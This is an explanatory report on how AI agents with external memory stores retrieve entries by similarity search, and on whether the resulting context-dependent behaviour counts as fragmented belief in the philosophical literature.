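# Selective Retrieval and Context-Dependent Belief in AI Agents with Stored Memory

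## How an agent with an external memory answers a request

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It reads a request, runs a search or some code, reads the result, and continues until it has finished the task. Many agents also have an external memory, or memory store, which is a collection of text entries that their software keeps outside the model and carries from one conversation to the next. It might hold a user's job and home town, the decisions a team made last month, or the commands that build a program. A store can grow to thousands of entries, but the agent usually reads only a handful for any single request, most often those that resemble it.

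Suppose a woman tells her assistant in March that she is allergic to peanuts, and the assistant saves a note. In June she asks, "What am I allergic to?" The question resembles the note, so the software retrieves it and the assistant answers correctly. A week later she asks for a Thai menu for eight people on Saturday. By now the assistant's memory holds dozens of notes about recipes, guests and her kitchen. If enough of them resemble this request more closely than the allergy note does, the software doesn't pass the allergy note to the model, which may well suggest chicken satay with peanut sauce.

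It would be odd to say that this assistant believes she is allergic to peanuts, given what it has just put on the menu, but about as odd to deny it, since it gives the right answer whenever she asks. Philosophers who write about human minds call such a belief fragmented, meaning that it is available for some purposes and not for others. The central question about selective retrieval is whether that description fits AI agents. A related practical question is whether users or attackers can take advantage of an agent that acts on different facts in different contexts, where a context is the request together with the circumstances in which the agent acts. The answers to both questions depend on how a note gets from the store to the model.

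### What the model has to go on

A language model is a network of simple units. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. Training adjusts these weights, and it normally stops once the developer releases the model. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* gives the example of a user telling a chatbot that it did well, which does not change the chatbot's weights.

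Everything the model works with therefore comes either from its weights or from the text it is given. Google Research's *Introducing Nested Learning* compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person can no longer form lasting new memories. Some experimental models are exceptions, such as the self-modifying model discussed in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026), but this report covers agents that don't modify their own weights. Retraining a model after every conversation isn't an easy solution, because new training tends to overwrite what the weights already held. So developers mostly use text to store what an agent should remember.

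That text has an effect only when it reaches the prompt, which is all the text the model reads when it produces one answer: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, the results of any tools, and whatever memories the software has added. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, write the arrangement down in two lines:

*m* = Retrieve(*M*, *o*)

*a* ~ π(*a* | *I*, *o*, *m*)

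Here *M* is the entire memory store, *o* is what the agent has just observed (such as a request), and *m* is the part of the store that retrieval returns. In the second line, the model π chooses an action *a* based on its fixed instructions *I*, the observation *o* and the retrieved entries *m*. That line does not include the full store *M*, so an entry that is in *M* but not in *m* has no influence on this answer.

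### From one conversation to the next

*MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for memory systems, divides the systems' work into summarising, storing and retrieving. The cycle starts during or at the end of a conversation, when the software, usually with the help of a language model, extracts what seems worth keeping. Mem0, one of the systems tested, breaks conversations into single facts. Another, A-MEM, has a language model write descriptive notes and link them to one another.

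Information can already be lost at this stage. In an example from Garg and colleagues, "I am deathly allergic to peanuts" is shortened to "allergic to peanuts", which permanently removes the severity. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes the same loss happening more slowly in agents that keep condensing their own history. An instruction from the first day never to call the production database directly may survive one round of summarising but disappear by the third.

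The software then compares the new material with what the store already holds. It may add an entry, merge two, overwrite an old one, delete one, or do nothing.

When a new request arrives later, the model has no trace of the earlier conversation. Before it answers, the software searches the store and pastes some entries into the prompt beside the request, often under a heading that marks them as memories. The model reads all of this and replies, and the reply can become material for new entries. Du points out that this makes a feedback loop, since the agent's decisions shape what it writes down, which in turn shapes its later decisions. If the woman's assistant plans a satay dinner, the store may soon contain a note that she served satay, which will closely resemble the next request for a Thai menu.

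Much of this machinery comes from retrieval-augmented generation, a technique in which software fetches passages from a body of documents, originally Wikipedia, and gives them to a model along with a question. In *Learning to Remember*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) distinguish memory from this technique because a memory system must also determine what to store, when to revise it, how to settle conflicts and what to delete. For the peanut case, a more important difference is where the search query comes from. Someone searching an encyclopedia types a question about what they want to know. According to *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on the design of personal agents, a search of agent memory has to start from an inferred state of the task and should return earlier decisions, preferences and history. The woman asks only for a menu, so the software has to work out from that request what to look for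 in its memory.

### Finding the nearest entries

The most common way to search a store uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. The model that produces embeddings is trained to give related texts similar lists. If each list had only two numbers, one could plot the texts on a map, with notes about cooking in one region and notes about tax returns in another. Real embeddings work the same way but use many more numbers. OpenAI's developer guide *Vector embeddings* gives default lengths of 1,536 for the smaller of the company's two newer embedding models and 3,072 for the larger.

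Software usually compares two embeddings by computing their cosine similarity. Each embedding can be pictured as an arrow from a common origin, and cosine similarity depends only on the angle between the arrows. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. OpenAI recommends cosine similarity but says the choice of measure typically makes little difference.

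Simon Willison, a software developer, used this method to list related articles at the bottom of each page of his website. He computed an embedding for each of his 472 articles, then measured each article's cosine similarity to all the others and picked the 10 closest.

A memory store works in much the same way, but the search starts from a request. The software embeds each entry when writing it. When a request comes in, the software embeds it with the same embedding model, ranks the entries by similarity, and takes the *k* nearest, where the developer chooses *k*. This is usually called top-*k* search. Similarity retrieval is the general term for picking entries by how close their embeddings are to the request's.

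The system selects entries by rank. If *k* is 5, it leaves the sixth entry out of the prompt, however important that entry is and however narrowly it missed. The top five go in even if none of them is useful, unless the developer has also set a minimum score. Whether an entry gets in therefore depends on the other entries in the store as well as on its own content. The allergy note might have made the top five in March, when the store was nearly empty.

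In *Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) call a flat store of independent entries with top-*k* search the simplest and most widely used kind of memory. Three of the four systems that Garg and colleagues tested retrieve by embedding this way. The fourth, StructMem, keeps a graph of people, things and events and returns the part of the graph around whatever the request mentions.

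Du thinks many designers give too little thought to what to search with. A user who types "Why did that crash?" needs the crash log from two sessions ago, but the entry most similar to those words is probably something else. Developers can have a model rewrite the request before the search, run several differently worded searches and merge the results, or add the agent's current subgoal to the query. These methods help only to the extent that a person or model can guess from the request what the useful entry would look like.

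### Three ways into the prompt

In the standard arrangement, similarity retrieval selects memory entries and adds them to the prompt before the model reads anything, so the model does not influence which entries are selected.

An agent can also run its own searches. The model reads the request, writes a search query or asks to open a file, looks at what comes back, and decides whether to search again. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes this as loading information "just in time". In an example from *Memory tool*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, a user asks for help replying to a customer service ticket. Claude asks to see its memory directory, and the application returns a listing with two files, one of customer service guidelines and one of refund policies. Claude chooses to open the guidelines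 based only on the file names and sizes in the listing. The guidelines include an instruction to address customers by their first name. Claude offers to help on that basis and asks for the details of the ticket.

In *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built REFIND to see how far this approach can go. The system uses no summaries or embeddings. It keeps the raw chat logs and lets the model search them by keyword for up to four rounds. By default, each round returns five matches, with two turns of conversation on either side of each. The model saves useful passages as notes and can restrict a search to a range of dates. If its keywords fail, it changes them and tries again, which a single similarity search does not allow. The model must still recognize that it needs to search, though. Li and colleagues present REFIND as a tool for precise questions about what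 a chat archive contains, and success on such questions is weak evidence that a model planning a menu would search for "allergy".

Always-loaded memory avoids that difficulty by putting the same summary or profile in every prompt. For example, Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, keeps notes for itself in a folder with an index file. The software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever is less, at the start of every conversation. More detailed notes are in separate topic files, which Claude opens only when it judges that it needs them. Claude may therefore work on a task without seeing a relevant fact that is stored only in a topic file.

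Products tend to mix these methods. *SemaClaw* reports that most production systems search once when a task begins and let the agent search again during the task, and Claude Code combines its always-loaded index with searches it starts itself. So one agent can always have some facts in its context and see others only when a search retrieves them, and the user may not know which are which.

### Why the agent does not read everything

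A model's context window is the limit on the length of its prompt. Developers measure it in tokens, units of text about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. Jiang and colleagues give 128,000 to a million tokens as the range for current long windows. Du imagines an agent that handles 50 interactions a day. If each came to only 100 tokens, a year of them would make about 1.8 million, too many to fit in even a million-token window, so some would have to be left out of the prompt.

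Loading the whole history has drawbacks even when it fits in the prompt. Every token can interact with every other, so doubling the prompt's length roughly quadruples the number of token pairs. A longer prompt also reduces accuracy. Du cites the finding that models recall information from the middle of a long prompt less reliably than information near the beginning or end. Anthropic's engineers report that recall declines in all models as the prompt grows, though more gradually in some than in others. They wrote this when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was new, and expected this decline to affect context windows of every size for the foreseeable future.

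Some measurements suggest that an agent answers better when it retrieves selected parts of its history than when it reads all of it, but the benefit depends on how well it selects. Li and colleagues compared methods on six benchmarks with about 2,800 questions in total, using the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, for every method. The model averaged 41.1 per cent when it worked from the long history directly, 48.8 with a single keyword search, and 58.2 with REFIND's repeated searches. Retrieval by embedding scored no higher than 41.8 with any of the four embedding models tested. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and a stronger one might lose less by reading everything. Du reports a larger gap on MemoryArena, a benchmark of linked tasks spread over several sessions, where replacing an agent that manages its memory with one that relies on a long prompt cut the completion rate from over 80 per cent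 to roughly 45.

The case for selection is much weaker when the store is small. LoCoMo, a common test of conversational memory, averages about 20,000 tokens, and Jiang and colleagues note that this fits comfortably in a modern context window. A developer with a store of that size could include all of it in every prompt. The woman's allergy note would then be in the prompt each time she asked for a menu, and the only remaining risk would be that the model suggested the satay despite the note.

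## What it means for belief to be fragmented

When the memory store is too large to load in full, the assistant may keep answering a question about peanuts correctly in one conversation and put them on the menu in another. People do something similar. Egan, in *Fragmented Models of Belief* (2021), describes someone watching a film at home during a thunderstorm. The power goes out, the television goes dark, and the viewer heads upstairs to check email on the computer. The viewer already knows that computers need electricity and that a power cut affects the whole house, but doesn't use that knowledge when deciding to go upstairs. When the computer doesn't start, the viewer slaps their forehead, which is not how people react to learning something new.

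The usual philosophical models of belief have trouble explaining this case. They attribute a single body of beliefs to each person and use it to explain everything the person does on purpose. The trip upstairs makes no sense if that body includes the fact about the computer, and the slap on the forehead makes no sense if it doesn't. Philosophers who speak of fragmented belief give up the assumption that all of a person's beliefs are active all the time.

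### Lewis's street and Stalnaker's belief states

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis described his own mistaken beliefs about Princeton. He once believed that Nassau Street ran east–west, that the nearby railroad ran north–south, and that the two were parallel, each to within 20 degrees. These beliefs can't all be true, but Lewis denied that he had ever believed all three together as a single claim. He wrote that his beliefs came in overlapping fragments, and that different situations brought different fragments into action. One fragment held the direction of the street, another held the direction of the railroad, and both included the belief that the two were parallel. Once he put the fragments together, he immediately changed his mind and decided that both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

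Egan argues that Lewis's behavior doesn't fit the alternative view, that he had one inconsistent set of beliefs. In Egan's version of the story, Lewis points across the street when asked which way is north on Nassau Street, and along the track when asked on the train. He never behaves like a man who thinks Princeton is geometrically impossible, and it is hard to say what such a man would do. In each place he acts on a sensible map, but the maps disagree. Egan borrows a metaphor from the philosopher Seth Yalcin, in which a person's beliefs are an atlas and each action follows one of its pages.

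Lewis applied the idea not only to minds but to any "corpus" of information, including encyclopedias and data banks. He thought that either the way a corpus is stored or the way it is used could keep it from appearing all at once. He also mentions the logician Nuel Belnap, who had worked on containing contradictions in the data bank of a question-answering computer. Lewis notes that Belnap did not go as far as suggesting that people and the computer might solve the problem in similar ways. In an agent with top-*k* search, the fragmentation comes from how the store is used, since the whole store is in one place.

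In *Inquiry* (1984), Robert Stalnaker arrived at the idea of separate belief states through a different problem. He represents what someone believes as a set of possible worlds, meaning all the ways things could be that the person hasn't ruled out. Someone believes that it is raining if it is raining in every one of those worlds. The awkward result is that people believe everything that follows from their beliefs, since it is also true in all of those worlds. Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, give the example of a first-year student who accepts the basic axioms of arithmetic and would therefore already believe Fermat's Last Theorem.

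Part of Stalnaker's answer is that one person can be in several belief states at once, each with its own set of possible worlds. Bjerring and Tang illustrate this with a football match. A person believes in one state that it is raining, and in another that AC Milan's game will be cancelled if it rains. If they never combine the two beliefs, they won't conclude that the game is cancelled. Stalnaker stresses that both states can be stable and show up in different situations, so the person need not be wavering. The assistant's case is similar, since the allergy note need not change between the direct question and the request for a menu.

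### One row for each condition

Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo turned this idea into a model in *Fragmentation and information access* (2019), which begins with the telephone book. In the early 1980s hackers prized reverse phone books, which contain the same listings as ordinary ones but sort them by number. A hacker who had a number could find the name at once in a reverse book, but would have had to read hundreds of pages of an ordinary one. Elga and Rayo add that database designers face this problem constantly, because a layout that makes information easy to reach for one purpose often makes it harder to reach for another. A memory store that software searches by embedding has the same limitation, since it is poor at retrieving information that matters to a request but doesn't resemble it.

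Human memory is often like this too. In another of their examples, Jack's neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately says that she is the person in 23-H. If someone asks who lives in 23-H, he groans and can't come up with the name. If we simply say Jack believes that the person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden, we would expect him to answer both questions, and if we simply say he doesn't, we would expect him to answer neither.

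Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, make the same point with a crossword. Two people are looking for an English word that ends in MT. One writes "dreamt" and the other leaves the squares blank, although both can spell the word and would say yes if asked whether it ends in MT. Both have the information, but only one can get at it for the purpose of filling in the squares.

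An access table records these differences. Each row pairs a condition with the information available to the agent under it. Here is a small one for the woman's assistant:

| Condition | Information available |
|---|---|
| She asks, "What am I allergic to?" | She is allergic to peanuts |
| She asks for a Thai menu for eight | Her recipes, her guests and her kitchen; nothing about peanuts |
| She asks for help with her tax return | Her job and home town; nothing about peanuts |

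Limited access is harmless in the last row because filling in a tax return doesn't require knowing about peanuts. Egan makes a similar point about driving around Baltimore without thinking of the streets of New Brunswick. Limited access becomes a fault when it leaves out information relevant to the task, as in the menu row.

In Elga and Rayo's full model, each row contains a credence function, which assigns a degree of belief between 0 and 1 to every way things might be. For the struggling crossword solver, the function for a situation in which "dreamt" has come to mind gives high credence to its being a word with that spelling. The function for a situation in which it hasn't come to mind gives this low credence. An agent in condition *c* should then choose the act *a* that has the highest expected utility by the function for that row. In its simplest form, that means maximising

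Σ *P*꜀(*w*) × *U*(*a*, *w*)

where *P*꜀(*w*) is the credence that row *c* gives to the possible world *w*, *U*(*a*, *w*) is the value of doing *a* in that world, and the sum runs over all the worlds.

Suppose satay is worth 10 if the woman has no allergy and −100 if she has one, while a dish without peanuts is worth 8 either way. With the note in its context, the assistant's credence in the allergy is 0.99, so the expected value of satay is 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × (−100) = −98.9. Without the note, its credence might be 0.01, as it would be for a stranger. The expected value of satay is then 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−100) = 8.9, which is higher than the 8 for the safe dish.

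By this rule, the assistant acts rationally when it proposes the satay. That seems too generous because, as Egan points out in *Comments on Elga and Rayo* (2021), the rule identifies poor choices given the information an agent uses, but not failures to use information the agent should have used. His example is someone who keeps working because a promise to pick the children up from school never came to mind. Most failures of selective retrieval are of this kind, so an evaluation that tests only whether the model reasoned well from its prompt will miss them.

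#### Local coherence

Elga and Rayo also want to say how much logic a sensible but limited agent must know. In their example, Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a very hard logic problem within seconds, and the solution is written on a note within easy reach. It is obviously reasonable for Watson to look at the note. But standard decision theory implies that looking would gain him nothing, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1 and so treats Watson as already certain of the solution.

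Dropping the demands of logic altogether would let Watson be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. One might try to demand only the obvious steps, so that whenever *A* obviously entails *B*, the credence *q*(*B*) must be at least as high as *q*(*A*). But a proof is a chain of obvious steps, and along such a chain

*q*(*A*₁) ≤ *q*(*A*₂) ≤ … ≤ *q*(*A*ₙ)

so *q*(*A*₁) ≤ *q*(*A*ₙ) as well, even if it would take an expert hours to see that the first sentence entails the last. With a single credence function, anyone who gets all the obvious steps right gets the hard ones right too.

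Elga and Rayo propose local coherence as a way out, which applies the demand to each condition separately. In each condition, the agent must respect the obvious entailments among the sentences it is attending to. Other obvious entailments become available as its attention moves, and no single condition has to contain the whole chain. The theory can then also address what would be worth attending to next, and it allows Watson to look at the note.

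The design of an AI agent does not guarantee even this much. A search may return two entries that contradict each other, and the model may miss an obvious consequence of what it has just read. For such an agent, it is safer to read the right-hand column of the table as listing information that can guide the action, without assuming that the agent has worked out what follows from it. The 2019 paper is compatible with this reading, because it does not commit to a way of representing the state of mind in each row.

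### When unity would be worse

It is natural to think of fragmentation as the price of a small working memory. Elga and Rayo cite Christopher Cherniak, who argued in 1983 that any creature with a memory organised like ours has to search it selectively, because searching all of it would take too long. On that view, someone with unlimited processing power would have no excuse for being fragmented. Andy Egan (2008), in *Seeing and believing*, argues that this is wrong. Together with the summary he gives in his later paper, his argument comes to this:

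1. An agent may have ways of forming beliefs that are unreliable and that nonetheless produce belief immediately.
2. The agent is stuck with them.
3. In a unified mind, every belief is available for every inference and every action, so a false belief from such a source can spread to other beliefs and misdirect a great deal of behaviour.
4. In a fragmented mind, the same belief can stay in a fragment that guides only some behaviour, while another fragment keeps what the evidence supports.
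5. So an agent of this kind can be better off fragmented, however much processing power it has.

Egan adds that some human belief-forming mechanisms, including perceptual ones, may work this way. The argument compares the fragmented agent with the unified agent it would otherwise be, whose errors would spread throughout its beliefs, not with a unified agent whose beliefs are accurate. It therefore depends heavily on its first two premises. An agent that could hold a doubtful belief tentatively, or check it before accepting it, wouldn't need fragmentation to contain its errors.

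An agent with a memory store fits the first premise well, since the software that writes entries makes mistakes and the model often accepts entries without question. The second premise fits less well, because a developer can change how the software writes and checks entries. Egan's quarantine separates doubtful beliefs from well-supported ones, whereas similarity retrieval selects entries by their resemblance to the request. A false note about a guest's diet will tend to come up when the woman asks what that guest can eat, which is when it does the most harm. So the argument supports deliberately keeping untrusted entries separate, but gives much less support to top-*k* search. It does show that loading every entry wouldn't automatically be best, even with an unlimited context window.

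### What fragments fail to explain

Bjerring and Tang argue that fragmentation doesn't explain why people don't know all of logic, because the same problem arises within each fragment. They accept, at least for the sake of argument, that minds are fragmented. Suppose that within one fragment someone knows a set of premises and the rules of inference needed for a long proof. The premises are true in every world that the fragment leaves open. The sentence derived by the first rule is then true in all those worlds too, and so is the sentence derived at each later step, including the conclusion. So the person already knows the conclusion in that fragment, however hard the proof is.

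Local coherence has the same problem. The critical paper *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* gives a short version of the objection. Suppose someone can see that *s*₁ entails *s*₂ and that *s*₂ entails *s*₃, and can answer questions about both entailments in the same condition. Because the credence function for that condition is coherent, it must also respect the entailment from *s*₁ to *s*₃, which the person may be unable to see.

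A defender can reply that the premises and rules are scattered across different fragments. The critics find this far-fetched, and the paper quotes the philosopher Soysal, who points out that chess players don't stop knowing the rules while they look at the board. A defender can also reply that the knowledge is available in one condition and missing in the others. But then the person should act on it in that one condition, and there may be no situation in which they would. The critics seem to be right here, and fragmentation can't be the whole explanation of logical ignorance. The allergy note is different because it records a fact the agent was told, which the agent couldn't work out from the recipes and guest lists in the prompt.

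*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* then offers a rival explanation: all limits on access come from how a system processes its representations. It describes a machine that takes two formulas and tries to turn the first into the second within a fixed time. The machine can turn *s*₁ into *s*₂ and *s*₂ into *s*₃, but it runs out of time when trying to turn *s*₁ into *s*₃, so its failure doesn't come from divided beliefs.

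The paper applies this to Lewis as well. If one fragment included the beliefs that the street ran east–west and that the railroad was parallel to it, that fragment also entailed that the railroad didn't run north–south. Lewis should then have acted in some situation as though the railroad didn't run north–south, and perhaps he never did. Perhaps he simply hadn't put the two beliefs together. Lewis doesn't describe his behaviour closely enough to settle this, but Egan's fuller version of the story supplies the details a fragmentationist needs.

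Both accounts can apply to an AI agent. The search is a processing mechanism that explains why the note doesn't reach the model. The paper also gives a useful condition for calling the result fragmentation, which is that the information must guide behaviour in at least some context. The allergy note meets this condition because it guides the answer whenever the woman asks what she is allergic to. An entry that no request could retrieve would not meet it and would be better described as lost.

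#### Norby's charge of triviality

Norby objects more generally, in *Against fragmentation* (2014), that talk of fragments only redescribes what it is supposed to explain. He considers the rule that someone who believes *p* will act as though *p* is true whenever the fragment containing that belief is active. As far as Norby can see, a fragment being active means that the beliefs in it are guiding behaviour, so the rule reduces to the claim that people act as though *p* is true when they act as though *p* is true.

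He also doubts that anything in psychology corresponds to a fragment. Memories come back one at a time, in response to cues. Someone who can't name the capital of Oregon may remember it when given the letters "Sal". Two memories in the same subsystem of the brain can have different cues, so a boundary that separated them would not match the divisions psychologists have found.

Elga and Rayo accept part of this. They say that an access table with a separate row for every tiny difference in circumstances would explain nothing, so the conditions that define each row must be broad enough to reveal a pattern and narrow enough to fit what the agent does. They don't claim that the rows match parts of the mind. Egan considers how to draw the rows an open and urgent question.

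In *The Fragmentation of Belief*, Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) claim that fragments are real, separate data structures that the mind can access independently. On their view, the mind tolerates contradictions between fragments but not within one. Part of their evidence comes from animal conditioning. A dog learns in one place that a bell means food. In a second place, it hears the bell without food until it stops salivating. Back in the first place, the bell makes it salivate again, with no new training. Researchers have found that the old response returns even after 160 trials of unlearning. This fits the idea that the dog has a second copy of the association, which the unlearning elsewhere did not change. However, a conditioned response is very different from a belief about street directions, and Bendaña and Mandelbaum set aside the question of whether conditioning produces beliefs or mere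 associations.

Norby's complaint is much weaker when applied to AI agents. He grants that the rule would not be trivial if it included the actual conditions under which each belief becomes active. Psychologists have to discover those conditions piecemeal in people, but anyone with access to an agent that uses similarity retrieval can compute them by embedding a request and checking which entries rank in the top *k*. They can therefore predict, before the agent acts, what stored information it will have available.

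Norby would answer that the prediction comes from the ranking and that the word "fragment" adds nothing to it. He is partly right, because the store has no fixed compartments. Lewis reused the same two maps, but a memory search picks entries individually, much as cues do in Norby's account, and can return a different set for every request. Still, Bendaña and Mandelbaum see no important difference between a mind that can access only one of two databases at a time and a mind that can access only half of one database. By that standard, a single store counts as fragmented if the agent's access to it depends on context.

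### Which part of the system has the belief?

All of these accounts describe minds, in which the memory and whatever uses it belong to the same person. An agent's memory is outside the model, so its belief could be the stored entry, the entry that reaches the prompt, or the information that guides what the agent does.

In 1998, Andy Clark and David Chalmers made the best-known case for counting stored text as belief. They described Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a notebook of what he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook and sets off. Inga wants to go too and recalls the address from memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that if Inga believed the museum was at that address before she recalled it, then Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because his notebook serves the same function as her memory.

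Clark and Chalmers name four features that make Otto's case convincing, which Aizawa quotes in a blog post, *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant, the information is directly available without difficulty, he automatically endorses what he finds, and the information is there because he endorsed it in the past. Aizawa reads these as necessary and sufficient conditions for information to be part of someone's mind. Chalmers replied under the post that he and Clark never meant them as necessary conditions, only as features that make the notion of belief clearly apply. Another commenter pointed out that ordinary people also often fail to recall things that are part of their minds.

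The allergy note fits the first two features poorly. It is relevant to planning a menu, but the assistant plans one without it. The note is readily available when the woman asks about allergies but unavailable when she asks for dinner. Otto can open his notebook whenever he suspects he needs it, which the model can't do in the standard arrangement. If every stored entry counted as a belief, the assistant would have believed the allergy existed while it planned the satay, and "belief" would be useless for predicting what the assistant will do. On Chalmers's reply, the note may still be a belief of some less clear kind. But the notebook case gives far more support for calling a note a belief if it comes up whenever it matters than if it comes up only on request.

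Identifying belief with whatever reaches the prompt is an improvement, because nothing in the store can affect an answer without getting there. But this definition also includes notes that the model doesn't use. The allergy note might be in the prompt and the model might still suggest satay, which is a use failure. Norby mentions a parallel in people. Psychologists who study how knowledge becomes active find that an active piece of knowledge may still have no effect on what a person does next.

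*Operative Contexts* (2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, distinguishes an AI agent's stored memory from its operative context, the information that actually guides its behaviour. The paper uses the term "silent contextual misalignment" for cases where outdated, uncertain or misplaced information guides an action and the user can't see that it does. It argues against evaluating memory by whether a system can recall past information, since an agent can pass such a test and still act on the wrong information. It also proposes that agents surface conflicts between memories before they act. The paper offers an argument and proposed tests rather than measurements, but its distinction fits the peanut case, where recall works but the menu is wrong.

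Since "context" already stands here for the request and the circumstances of the action, "operative belief" is a clearer name. An agent's operative belief in a given context is the information that guides its action in that context. It makes sense to locate belief here because this follows the philosophers, who introduced fragments to explain what people do in different situations, and because it can be tested. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* defines a system as having access to some information for a given behaviour if the behaviour would occur with the information but not without it. To test this in an agent, an experimenter can change "peanuts" to "shellfish" in the store, repeat the request and see whether the menu changes.

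An agent's belief is fragmented when its operative beliefs on the same question differ between contexts because different stored information is available in each. These beliefs can contradict each other, as Lewis's maps did, but they needn't. Jack can't answer when asked who lives in 23-H, and the assistant has no information about allergies when planning the menu, though it has plenty in other contexts.

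The word "because" excludes a case that Norby uses against the whole idea. Someone who hears "the man with the gold tooth stole my hat" may go along with the description for the sake of the conversation, while knowing that the tooth isn't gold. That person acts as though the tooth is gold, so a theory that equates belief with acting on something in some circumstances would count playing along as belief. An agent that cooks with peanuts in a story at the user's request is in the same position. Its behaviour differs because of the request, and would still differ if the allergy note were in the prompt. Use failures are also excluded, because the note is available and the model ignores it. In practice, distinguishing these cases from one another and from plain forgetting takes tests designed for the purpose.

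#### The view that there is no belief here

Many readers will feel that the assistant doesn't believe anything. Its store is a file, which no more has beliefs than a recipe box with an allergy card in it. The model has learned to produce suitable text, and between conversations it keeps nothing of what the woman told it. This reaction has some support in the traditional philosophical view of belief. As Norby describes that view, someone who believes something acts on it across a wide range of circumstances, and failing to do so in ordinary situations shows that they don't believe it. Planning a dinner menu is an ordinary situation, so an assistant that overlooks the allergy there would not count as believing in it. Norby concedes, though, that this view doesn't seem to explain cases like Lewis's. Egan raises a deeper doubt in a footnote, where he asks how variable a subject's access to information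 can be before we should say that there is no single lasting subject. That conclusion is more plausible for an agent whose only link between conversations is a text store than for any human being.

Eric Schwitzgebel takes a middle position, treating a belief as a cluster of dispositions. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will tend to say so, look there when they want one, offer one to a thirsty guest and be surprised to find none. People who have only some of these dispositions are in what he calls a state of in-between belief. The assistant is disposed to say that the woman is allergic but is not disposed to leave peanuts out of her dinner. On this view, once we have listed what the assistant will and won't do, there may be no further fact about whether it really believes the woman is allergic.

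Most of what matters in practice holds whichever view is right. Bendaña and Mandelbaum invite readers who want to reserve "belief" for more respectable states to substitute "information", and point out that questions about how a system stores and accesses its information remain. Elga and Rayo designed access tables to apply even to creatures with radically different mental architectures. "Operative belief" can likewise be read as a claim about what guides the agent's actions, without implying that the agent understands or experiences anything.

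The woman would have the same reason to worry about the satay whether or not the assistant has beliefs, but the kind of criticism one can make would change. If it has beliefs, its inconsistency may be a failure of rationality, and one can ask, as philosophers ask about people, whether someone could exploit the inconsistency by betting against the assistant. Otherwise, the inconsistency is a fault in the design of a tool.

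## How similarity search gives each context its own set of memories

Whether the assistant's inconsistency is a lapse of rationality or a design fault, it has causes that one can check. The argument that selective retrieval gives an agent different operative beliefs in different contexts has four premises:

1. The store holds more entries than the software loads into any one prompt.
2. The entries that the software loads depend on the request.
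3. The loaded entries guide what the agent does.
4. Nothing afterwards compares the answers from different contexts and brings them into line.

If all four premises hold, an agent can treat the same question differently in different contexts even though every entry in its store is true. Each premise describes a design choice, so a developer can make any of them false.

Agents with large stores satisfy the first premise by a wide margin. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran an agent that answers questions about hospital records. When it saved every task, its store grew to 2,411 records, and it read four of them at a time. A driving agent in the same study read one record out of as many as 2,125. The premise fails when a store is small enough for the agent to load all of it.

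### A supplier that is reliable in one context

The following example is invented, including all its numbers. A company's purchasing agent keeps several hundred notes and loads the two nearest to each request. It ranks them by cosine similarity, which for a request with embedding *q* and a note with embedding *m* is

cos(*q*, *m*) = Σ *q*ᵢ*m*ᵢ / (√Σ*q*ᵢ² × √Σ*m*ᵢ²)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the two arrows, so only their directions affect the score. With embeddings of two numbers, a request at (3, 1) and a note at (2, 0) score 6 / (√10 × 2), or about 0.95. A note at (1, 4) scores 7 / (√10 × √17), or about 0.54.

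Three of the agent's notes are about a supplier called Harrow. Here are those notes and one other, with their scores against two requests. No other note scores above 0.30 on either request.

| Note | "Find the cheapest brackets we can get by Friday" | "Which suppliers run late?" |
|---|---|---|
| Harrow has the lowest price for brackets | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Harrow has a full stock of brackets | 0.66 | 0.41 |
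| The workshop needs brackets with 8 mm holes | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Harrow delivered six of its last ten orders late | 0.46 | 0.74 |

For the first request the software loads the notes on price and stock. The model sees a cheap supplier with the goods on the shelf and puts the chance that Harrow's next order arrives on time at 0.9. For the second request the software loads the notes on late deliveries and stock, and the model puts the same chance at 0.4. As an access table:

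| Condition | Information available | Chance that Harrow's next order is on time |
|---|---|---|
| The user wants cheap brackets by Friday | Harrow is cheapest and has full stock | 0.9 |
| The user asks which suppliers run late | Harrow has full stock and delivered six of its last ten orders late | 0.4 |

The difference is large enough to change the decision. Suppose Harrow is £200 cheaper than a rival that is never late, and a missed Friday delivery costs £1,000. If the probability of on-time delivery is 0.9, the expected cost of lateness is £100, so Harrow is the better choice. If it is 0.4, the expected cost is £600, so the agent should use the rival. The agent will order from Harrow because it places the order in response to the buying request, where its estimate is 0.9.

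Loading more notes helps, but the estimate changes all at once. With *k* = 3, the software adds the note about 8 mm holes to the buying request, which is useful but doesn't affect the estimate. With *k* = 4, it also adds the note about late deliveries, the estimate drops to 0.4, and the two contexts agree. If staff then save ten more notes about bracket prices, the note about late deliveries may fall to fourteenth place, which would return the estimate to 0.9.

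A developer could set *k* much higher. Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko (2026), in *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*, tested systems on questions about 81 research papers. A system called Graphiti easily scored highest while returning up to 2.6 million characters per question, but its knowledge-graph output came close to last when they limited every system to about 30,000. So volume can make up for poor selection, but Wang, Thomas and colleagues (2026) report in *Memory makes the difference* that irrelevant memories made conversational agents' replies less relevant to the topic and less attentive to the user's constraints.

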